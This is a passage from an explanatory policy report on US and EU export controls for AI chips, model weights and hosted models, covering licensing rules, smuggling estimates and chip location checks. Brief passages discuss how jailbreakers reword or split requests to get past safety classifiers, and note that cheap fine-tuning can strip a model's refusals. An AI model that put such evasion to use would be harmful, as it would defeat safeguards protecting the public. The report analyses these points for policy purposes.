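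Data centres that were already serving covered companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Applying by then is not enough, so even an operator that files promptly depends on how quickly BIS processes applications. Data centres without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

The legal basis for this deadline is shaky. WilmerHale point out that BIS doesn't identify the prohibition that the licence would lift for an existing data centre. The provision on changes of use doesn't obviously supply one, because an operator that keeps the same customers hasn't changed how its data centre is used. BIS also applies the deadline to data centres that provide "significant" computing power, but doesn't define "significant". WilmerHale think it probably means the 12,000,000 threshold. If BIS meant something lower, operators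 with much smaller Chinese customers would need licences too. In practice, many operators may apply anyway, because any that hope to buy Nvidia's next chips need to stay on good terms with BIS.

### The exclusion for recommender systems

Chinese companies also rent chips to recommend videos and products to users. BIS considers this use harmless enough to exclude from the data-centre control, provided that the system is "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, and someone reports the arrangement to BIS. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. An online shop that uses a language model to write its product suggestions would therefore not qualify.

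A company such as ByteDance could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Malaysia to rank videos without counting towards the threshold. If it trained a language model on the same chips at night, it would lose the exclusion, but the operator might not notice, because both jobs consist largely of the same kind of arithmetic. The operator has to inspect the customer's software or trust the customer's account of what it is running, and a company is unlikely to welcome inspection of the ranking system its business depends on.

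### Five countries with a wider rule

The data-centre control works only if someone finds out who is renting. BIS also requires suppliers to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of these countries, whatever the chips are for. This requirement doesn't depend on knowing who is renting. BIS added it because it considers the risk of diversion to prohibited users too high. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Holland & Knight also list a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

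BIS requires no licence for deliveries to recipients that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. According to National Law Review (2026), the supplier must in return report each month the parties to each transaction, their ultimate parents, and the product, quantity and TPP. For other recipients, BIS decides case by case, considering how good the country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with American enforcement. A Malaysian hospital therefore needs a licence for eight H100s, while an American cloud company opening a large data centre nearby needs none.

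The American company still has to watch its tenants, because the exemption covers only the five-country requirement. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a delivery of 1,000 H100s:

| Data centre | H100s rented by a Chinese company | Five-country licence | Data-centre licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | none | needed | not needed |
| US-owned, in Malaysia | none | not needed, but monthly reports | not needed |
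| US-owned, in Malaysia | 800 | not needed, but monthly reports | needed |
| German-owned, in Germany | 800 | not needed | needed |
| US-owned, in Virginia | 800 | not needed | not needed |

A Chinese company can rent 800 H100s in Virginia without the licence that the provider would need if the chips were in Germany. National Law Review explains that chips installed in the United States have never been exported, and that the regulations define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. This gap may worry American officials less because they can inspect or disconnect machines in Virginia far more easily than machines in Germany. But BIS's stated fear is that Chinese companies will use American chips to train and run models with military uses, which they can do just as well from Virginia.

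### Did the restriction already exist?

BIS says that section 744.23(a)(3), a rule from October 2023, already restricted some rentals. The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Most companies took this to mean an entity that receives the chips. In the November preamble, BIS says the phrase also covers such an entity if it pays for the chips or remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's total computing power. BIS advises anyone who broke the rule under this reading to report themselves.

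The 50% test has no minimum size and the new 12,000,000 TPP threshold ignores share, so a rental can trigger one without the other, and operators need to check both. If a Chinese company rents 600 of the 1,000 H100s in a small data centre, it uses 60% of the total but only about 9.5 million TPP, which triggers only the 50% test. If it rents 1,000 of the 20,000 H100s in a large data centre, it uses 5% of the total but about 15.8 million TPP, which triggers only the TPP threshold.

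BIS's reading has some support in the wording. "For" is broader than "to", and if someone builds a data centre in Malaysia solely to serve one Chinese company, it is natural to say that the chips are for that company. But the regulation never mentioned a 50% share, and an earlier BIS text gives the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider located abroad, which would receive the chips itself. In its May 2025 warning, BIS also treated rented training capacity as a reason for suspicion, which fits poorly with its current view that much of that capacity already needed a licence.

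Guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 31 May 2026 did not settle the matter. The guidance confirmed that exporters need licences for chips destined for Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). BIS (2026) added that the guidance did not require bona fide data-centre operators to stop using their chips if they were otherwise complying with the regulations. An operator with mostly Chinese tenants could easily have taken this as permission to carry on, though BIS can reply that such an operator was not complying. Morrison Foerster describe BIS's claims about past rentals as "contestable", and an operator that reported itself would be admitting to a violation it may not have committed.

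### Whether BIS has the authority

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind US export controls, lets BIS control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. WilmerHale doubts that the Act supports every part of the new rule, because BIS now appears to regulate a service that foreign companies provide to other foreign companies.

BIS's authority seems strongest over chip sellers. It has long made licences depend on what a buyer will do with a product, as with its 2022 restriction on items for Chinese supercomputers, and a seller who ships chips to a data centre is plainly exporting something. The case is weaker for an operator that already has the chips and signs up a new customer. BIS can argue that this is a transfer because the chips' end use has changed. Critics can cite BIS's own 2009 opinion that a provider of computing capacity does not send the user anything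 the regulations cover.

BIS also weakened its case by urging Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed the extra power. The House approved the bill in January 2026, by an overwhelming majority according to Li in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. A law that covered remote access itself could also reach data centres in the United States, because it would not depend on whether the chips had been exported.

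The bill had not become law by 18 November, when WilmerHale published their analysis. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026; "super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale take as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the text, but the rule applies in the meantime, and the deadline for existing data centres is only 29 days after comments close.

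## Which model or tool is restricted, and what counts as access to it?

Limits on chips restrict the computing power customers can use to train or run AI models. A government can also restrict a particular model, but models are harder to define than chips, which stay the same after they leave the factory. A developer can retrain a model, rename it or use its answers to train another one. Rule-makers have tried identifying models by name, by the amount of computation used to train them, by their measured capabilities, and by the size of the company that developed them.

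### Names

The US order of June 2026 identified the restricted models by name. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* quotes the licence requirement as applying to "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Officials can write such an order in minutes, and the company knows at once which products to withdraw. But the developer chooses the name, so if Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 slightly and released it under another name, the quoted words alone would not have settled whether the order covered it.

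A restriction that identifies models by name also leaves out other models that can do the same things. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress asked the Commerce Secretary whether the worrying capability was unique to one developer or also present in unrestricted models, including some with published weights. According to Rozenshtein, Anthropic said that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to one of them.

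### Training compute

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added a category called 4E091 to the US export control list. It covered unpublished model weights if training had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance. The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time.

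Under 4E091, exporters would have needed a licence for every destination, though companies from the United States and 18 close allies were exempt if they stored the weights securely. BIS would have refused everyone else by default. The control also covered models trained abroad on restricted American chips. Its deemed-export rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and the allied countries, whereas the June 2026 order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. BIS never enforced 4E091, and Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule removed it.

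The European Union uses a threshold ten times lower. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then test the model for dangerous capabilities, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties do not themselves restrict access, but *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate models, fine their providers and restrict access to the models.

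Developers can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That agrees with an Austrian regulator's estimate in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The model is at nearly four times the EU threshold, but it would have been below the American one even if Meta had kept the weights secret. A customer who rented 758 H100s would just exceed the limit in the November 2026 chip rule. Running them at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, the customer would need about 13 months to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶.

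A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training it, so it can tell early whether a compute threshold will apply. But compute is only loosely related to what a model can do. Digital Magazin points out that an efficiently designed model may be more dangerous than an inefficient one that used more compute. A fixed threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The Commission can change it without new legislation, according to MLex, and France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the amendments that took effect in July 2026 mainly postponed duties for high-risk systems. They appear to have left the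 threshold unchanged.

### Why published weights were exempt

4E091 did not cover published weights, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. US export regulations generally exempt published software and technology, an exemption that Harvard Law Review links to the constitutional protection of free speech. Restricting published weights would also be ineffective, because a licence requirement cannot keep a file from foreigners when anyone can download it. BIS therefore also exempted closed models trained with less compute than it would take to match the best open one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved.

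Under the exemption, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to one company in India, but not to post them online for everyone. The White House's voluntary system for reviewing new models may have the same gap, because it reportedly leaves out open-weight models (Tech Brew, *The White House sets open weights free*).

If a company trained a published model further and kept the new weights secret, BIS required a licence for those weights only if the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. If the published model had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have added another 1 × 10²⁶ without a licence, since this is exactly 25% of the new total of 4 × 10²⁶. A company training a model from scratch would have reached the licensing threshold with the same number of additional operations.

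### Capability and company size

A rule based on capability targets the danger more directly. In the EU, training compute above a threshold creates only a presumption. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable, and a provider above it can argue that its model is an exception. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* (2026) notes that the relevant capabilities include finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. BIS could write a similar rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them in 0Y521, a holding category on the control list.

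A model's measured capability depends on the test, so a regulator has to specify the tasks, the passing score, the tools the model may use, whether its safeguards are on, and how much computation it may spend on each task. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 20% of attempts. In ten independent attempts, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A regulator who allows one attempt might classify the model as harmless, although an attacker who can make ten attempts would usually succeed. Developers also have a reason to aim just below the passing score, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fall just below export limits.

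California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies its strictest duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law requires safety plans and incident reports but doesn't restrict access. A revenue test spares start-ups the cost of compliance and is easy to check from a company's accounts. But it would be a poor basis for restricting a dangerous model, because a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's.

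Each method copes differently with changes that developers and users commonly make:

| Method | Fine-tuned version | Distilled copy | Renamed release | More computation at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | unclear unless the rule covers derivatives | missed | probably missed | still covered |
| Training compute | covered if the original's compute counts | missed if its own training was small | covered | has no effect on classification |
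| Measured capability | covered if retested | covered if capable enough | covered if retested | depends on the test's budget |
| Developer revenue | depends on who fine-tunes it | missed if a small firm made it | covered | has no effect on classification |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a small set of examples. Under EU guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the change is significant. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the Commission judges significance case by case but generally presumes a change is significant if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens, which might well be enough to remove its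 refusals, takes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a 50,000th of that threshold.

If the company doesn't know how much compute the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold was deliberately set high to spare most companies that adapt models. But Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that when the original provider continues training, the result always counts as the same model, so the provider cannot escape its duties by renaming the new version.

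Distilled copies are harder to cover with a compute rule. The AI Act's recitals count computation used to generate synthetic training data, but a company that obtained the data through another developer's API may not know how much computation that took. The total also usually excludes the much larger amount used to train the original model.

### Weights, hosted use and outputs

After choosing a model to restrict, a drafter has to decide what people may not do with it. Rozenshtein distinguishes between controlling the model's weights, particular outputs, and any use of the running model. Someone who copies Fable 5's weights can remove its safeguards, whereas Anthropic can filter the answers it sends to subscribers of the hosted version. Someone who has never used Fable 5 could still receive a program it wrote to break into a bank's servers, because a subscriber could forward it.

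These restrictions affect different people. A rule on weights mainly affects the developer's staff and any company that stores or runs the model on the developer's behalf. A rule on hosted use affects every customer in the restricted group, whatever they ask the model. A rule on outputs affects only people who want the forbidden answers, but the provider has to examine everyone's requests to enforce the rule.

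ECCN 4E091 controlled only model weights. Mayer Brown notes that the June 2026 order may have been the first time the Commerce Department treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department also treated API access as a "release" of the model, which is the most disputed part of the order.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* (2016), a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals controlled technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. When BIS adopted this definition, it explained in the Federal Register (2016) that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing. Some commenters wanted the regulation to say more explicitly that an inspection must "actually" reveal something. BIS thought the intent was clear and left the wording alone, so critics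 of the June order have to rely partly on BIS's explanation of the rule. BIS also wrote that, with two narrow exceptions, its regulations do not control services as such.

Using a hosted model reveals none of its weights, architecture or source code, so Harvard Law Review considers it "a considerable stretch" to call such use a release of the model. BIS had taken a similar view in its advisory opinions on cloud computing, which were still on its website when the order came out, according to Mayer Brown.

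The government could answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, so access to its answers is in effect access to the technology. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review replies with an analogy to object code. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it, so the possibility of distillation should not count as a release either.

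The analogy is helpful but limited, because the exclusion applies only to foreigners inside the United States, and sending object code abroad can still be an export. But a hosted model's foreign users don't receive its object code, so the government would still have to identify what Anthropic sent them. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so it is a good reason to limit how many one customer can collect, but a weak reason to stop a customer from asking a single question.

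Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, that a model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use other controlled items, which could include a model's instructions for building a cyberweapon. A provider clearly releases an answer by sending it, so this theory avoids the problem of potential access. But the June order did not identify particular outputs or the controlled items they would help to develop, and most of what a model writes, such as a holiday itinerary, has nothing to do with any controlled item. Also, until a user asks for it, a dangerous answer is only a possibility, so BIS's 2016 statement on potential access becomes relevant again.

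Two protections for free expression might also limit the government. One is the exemption for published software, but it is unlikely to cover a model whose developer keeps the weights secret. The other is a provision of US sanctions law that bars restrictions on "informational materials". Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 to build tools for lawyers, argued in a lawsuit that the model and its outputs qualify. Harvard Law Review points out that the export regulations do not contain this protection. It would matter more if the government used its sanctions powers, as the Treasury has already done to restrict some cloud services for Russia.

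The government's best case relies more on the purpose of export controls than on the definition of release. Congress authorised interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". If a model can write cyberweapons and users can get around its filters, officials may conclude that only blocking access will reliably block the dangerous answers. They could add that the old advisory opinions concerned ordinary software, which does not write new technical instructions on request.

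Critics object that this would justify a much narrower order. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses and users in specified countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners everywhere. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls that breadth unprecedented, although letters of this kind are common for chip exports. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could extend to many other cloud products with foreign users. Critics can also point to the House's bill on remote access.

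The critics seem to have the better argument about hosted use under the present text. The government has a stronger case on weights, since anyone who receives them has the model. It could also plausibly restrict specific outputs if it named the controlled items those outputs help to produce.

Legion's lawsuit could have tested this. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion sued on 23 June and that its developers included Canadians working from Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order exceeded the export control statute. Legion asked the court to vacate the order, but Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls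 on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the merits, and a judge may now consider the case moot. BIS's November rule did not settle the question either, because it regulates the movement and use of chips.

### Restricting one tool or one kind of request

A restriction can also leave a model available and remove only some of its capabilities. For example, a provider might turn off web browsing or block requests to write programs that exploit software flaws. Harmless users then lose much less than if the whole model were withdrawn, but the drafter has to define precisely what is forbidden.

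Naming a tool is rarely enough to restrict it. If an order prohibits a model's "web search" but lets it run code on a machine with an internet connection, the model can write a program that downloads the same pages. A drafter who wants to keep the model offline should therefore prohibit every means of reaching the internet. The order also has to specify which actions it covers, since reading an email is less risky than sending one.

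How far a developer can restrict a tool also depends on who runs it. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI run some tools, including web search and code execution, on their own servers, and can switch these off for one customer or for everyone. Business customers' administrators can often turn them off for their own staff. Other tools run on the customer's computers. The model writes a request in a set format, and the customer's software carries it out. The developer can refuse to produce requests in that format, but the customer can still copy code from an ordinary answer and run it.

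A drafter who wants to restrict a class of requests has to describe the forbidden content, any permitted users and what the provider should do with a matching request. This is difficult in cybersecurity because a defender and an attacker may send the same request. Mondaq notes that a model that can understand and modify complex software can both find vulnerabilities and fix them. Anthropic at first handled this by limiting an earlier Mythos model to vetted partners under its Project Glasswing programme. Providers can also refuse a request, send it to a weaker model or hold it for review.

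Providers usually detect forbidden requests with classifiers, smaller AI systems trained to recognise them. In 2025 Anthropic tested a pair of classifiers, one for requests and one for answers, on 10,000 artificial attempts to get past a Claude model's safeguards. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by about 24%.

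When forbidden requests are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block far more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests a day, of which 10,000 seek working exploits. A classifier that catches 95% of these and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest would stop 9,500 dangerous requests, miss 500, and block about 400,000 harmless ones. Attackers can get more requests past the classifier by rewording them or splitting them into parts that look innocent separately.

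An order that relies on a filter has to specify how often the filter may fail and who tests it. Fable 5 already had safeguards against cyberattacks, and the government restricted the whole model after researchers reportedly found a way around them. If officials tolerate no failures, the provider can comply only by switching the model off.

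## How do hardware and software differ as targets of a restriction?

Chips, model weights, hosted models and accounts differ in how easy they are to count, find, withhold or switch off. A restriction that works well against one can therefore be useless against another.

### The case for restricting chips

Researchers in compute governance, the regulation of AI through the computing power it needs, usually argue that chips are the easiest part of AI to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) gave the first full statement of this argument, which rests on four properties of chips.

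Large AI computers are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, in eight-chip servers that each draw 10.2 kilowatts, uses more than 25 megawatts before cooling, so its owner needs a huge building, a grid connection and permits. Chips are excludable, because a user must own them or rent them from someone who can disconnect them. They are quantifiable, because an inspector can count them and look up their speed. Their supply is concentrated, so a government needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies.

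Anyone who downloads data or an algorithm can pass it on at almost no cost, even after the original host removes it. Researchers call this the "copy problem". Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method. The US government tried to restrict access to it in the 1970s but failed.

An owner can hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite pictures don't show which models run there. Detection also depends on scale. One server of eight H100s draws about as much power as a home car charger, and running a single copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips. Inspectors are therefore far more likely to notice a company training a frontier model than one running a stolen copy.

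The argument groups trained models with data and algorithms. But a model is much easier to control if people only have accounts with its provider than if they hold its weights:

| Can someone... | Chip | Published weights | Hosted model | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| count it? | yes | no, copies leave no record | yes, the provider can log every request | yes, but one person may have several |
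| locate it? | only with inspections or a location check | no | yes, in the provider's data centres | roughly, from an internet address that the user can disguise |
| withhold it? | yes, before delivery | only before release | yes | yes |
| copy it? | no, that takes a factory | yes, almost free | not by ordinary use, though distillation can imitate it | users can share a login |
| take it back? | only by seizing it | no | yes, except for answers already sent | yes |
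| switch it off from afar? | the operator can, the maker usually can't | no | yes | yes |

A hosted model has most of the properties that make chips attractive to regulators, some to a greater degree. The provider can detect heavy use without satellite imagery and can refuse further requests, but it often doesn't know who the user is.

### How many chips do smugglers get through?

Smuggling into China suggests that restricted chips are less excludable in practice than in theory. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in chips with as much computing power as 660,000 H100s (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's AI computing power but only about 3% of the world's.

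The researchers estimated the total in two ways. They first listed publicly alleged diversions, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Their central guess was that investigators find a quarter of diverted chips, so each known chip implies four diverted chips. The plausible range for that share was 10% to 80%, which is the main reason the final estimate is so wide. They based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which are only loosely comparable.

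The other method starts from the Chinese black market. The researchers multiplied the number of dealers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method.

The two results agree fairly well, but both rest on weak evidence. Two cases make up about 90% of the alleged diversions. One involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 of them. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is investigating,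 and Megaspeed says it complies with export law. If its missing chips never reached China, the total for known diversions falls by about 40%. Epoch AI's model allows for that possibility.

The dealer method builds on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but called its stock figures patchy and probably unreliable. Trade records are a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as counting goods in transit differently, but this gap is very large.

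The prosecutions suggest that control over hardware can fail after the first sale. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro over $2.5 billion in sales to a South-East Asian company. According to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*, prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $510 million went on to China while the group staged dummy servers for inspectors. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports that the group allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels from real servers to the dummies. One defendant, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty.

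In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, over 130 servers containing B300 chips. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) calls this the first known indictment of an Nvidia worker for illegal exports. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that in October US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company, who allegedly used false paperwork to send servers with $300 million of Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

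In all three cases the alleged smugglers were intermediaries or insiders. Huang told the senators that diversion happens "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". An inspector can easily count chips in person, but after two resales the maker may not know which country a chip is in.

Being able to detect hardware might still have helped in the Super Micro case. US officials told Bloomberg that Nvidia should have noticed that the Thai buyer lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity its servers needed. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign.

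Smuggled hardware also costs more. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at up to twice the manufacturer's price, so the controls work partly like a tax even when they fail to keep the hardware out. A leaked model file would not keep such a markup for long, because each buyer could give away copies.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check could tell the maker or the government when a chip has moved. The usual proposal measures how quickly a chip answers, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how it works:

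1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures the delay and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The calculation works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and the landmark server is in Singapore. If the reply arrives after 5 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds.

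A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server. A slow reply may mean only that the network is congested. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that a software version of this check would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The check is much less precise than GPS, but export officials only need to know which country the chip is in.

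The method has gaps. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that it reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. A smuggler can also keep a chip offline, in which case the server can detect that it is missing but not where it went. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract the secret key, which would let another machine in Malaysia respond in place of a chip in China. They propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks instead, but have tested this only on a small scale so far. A chip that is in Malaysia also passes the check even if a company in Beijing is renting it.

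*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) put hardware-based location tracking in its lowest category of readiness, for tools without a working prototype. That rating now looks too pessimistic for simpler versions. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which customers install themselves, estimates location from communication delays to Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

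On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require some foreign cloud companies specialising in AI to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if they were all B300s, 100,000 chips would be less than 2% of the world stock that Epoch AI's figures imply for the end of 2025. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers who refuse to use the software, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

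### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of checking for advanced chips sent abroad. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on these chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The bill is not yet law, but Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

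The Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department choose the security method, which need not be a device inside the chip. A draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) lists on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and timing checks. The choice matters, given the dummy servers in the Super Micro case. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could have time to prepare.

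The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. It now requires some customers to use a similar tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend, at least for timing checks on chips that are online.

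Security is a better objection to compulsory location features. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that these features would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. China's cyber regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its chips, and Nvidia denies that there are any. The seriousness of the risk depends on the design, because software that only answers a signed message exposes much less than software that can change how the chip works.

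The bill does not require any mechanism that hinders a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*. A government could therefore find smuggled chips in Shenzhen and still be unable to stop them from running. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill next year, which would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. This could make chips almost as easy to cut off as accounts, but anyone who took over the licensing system might be able to shut down data centres around the world.

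Foreign customers may prefer chips without such features. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls that strict US satellite controls in 1998 led foreign manufacturers to sell satellites without American parts. He adds that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. That total doesn't measure computing power, and China was seeking chip independence long before the 2022 controls. Still, the fourth property, a small number of suppliers, is the one that restrictions can weaken.

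### Weights that people have already downloaded

Published weights have almost none of the properties that make chips governable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes up 405 gigabytes when stored at one byte per weight. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about 54 minutes, and the sender keeps the original. A court can order a website to remove the file, but that doesn't remove the copies on other people's drives, and there is no list of who has them.

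The same is true of stolen weights, except that the thief may prefer not to share them. A developer that discovers a theft can change its passwords but can't recover the stolen copy. Restrictions on weights therefore have to work before the first uncontrolled copy exists. Developers can secure their servers and limit who may use the model. Barnett and colleagues, who work at an institute that favours being able to halt dangerous AI, also list models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes, but they rate both as far from ready.

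A government still has some influence after a model is published. It can forbid companies under its jurisdiction to host the model, and serving it to millions of people takes thousands of chips. This may keep a dangerous model out of popular apps, but it does little to stop a criminal group that needs only a few dozen chips.

### Is a hosted model a chokepoint?

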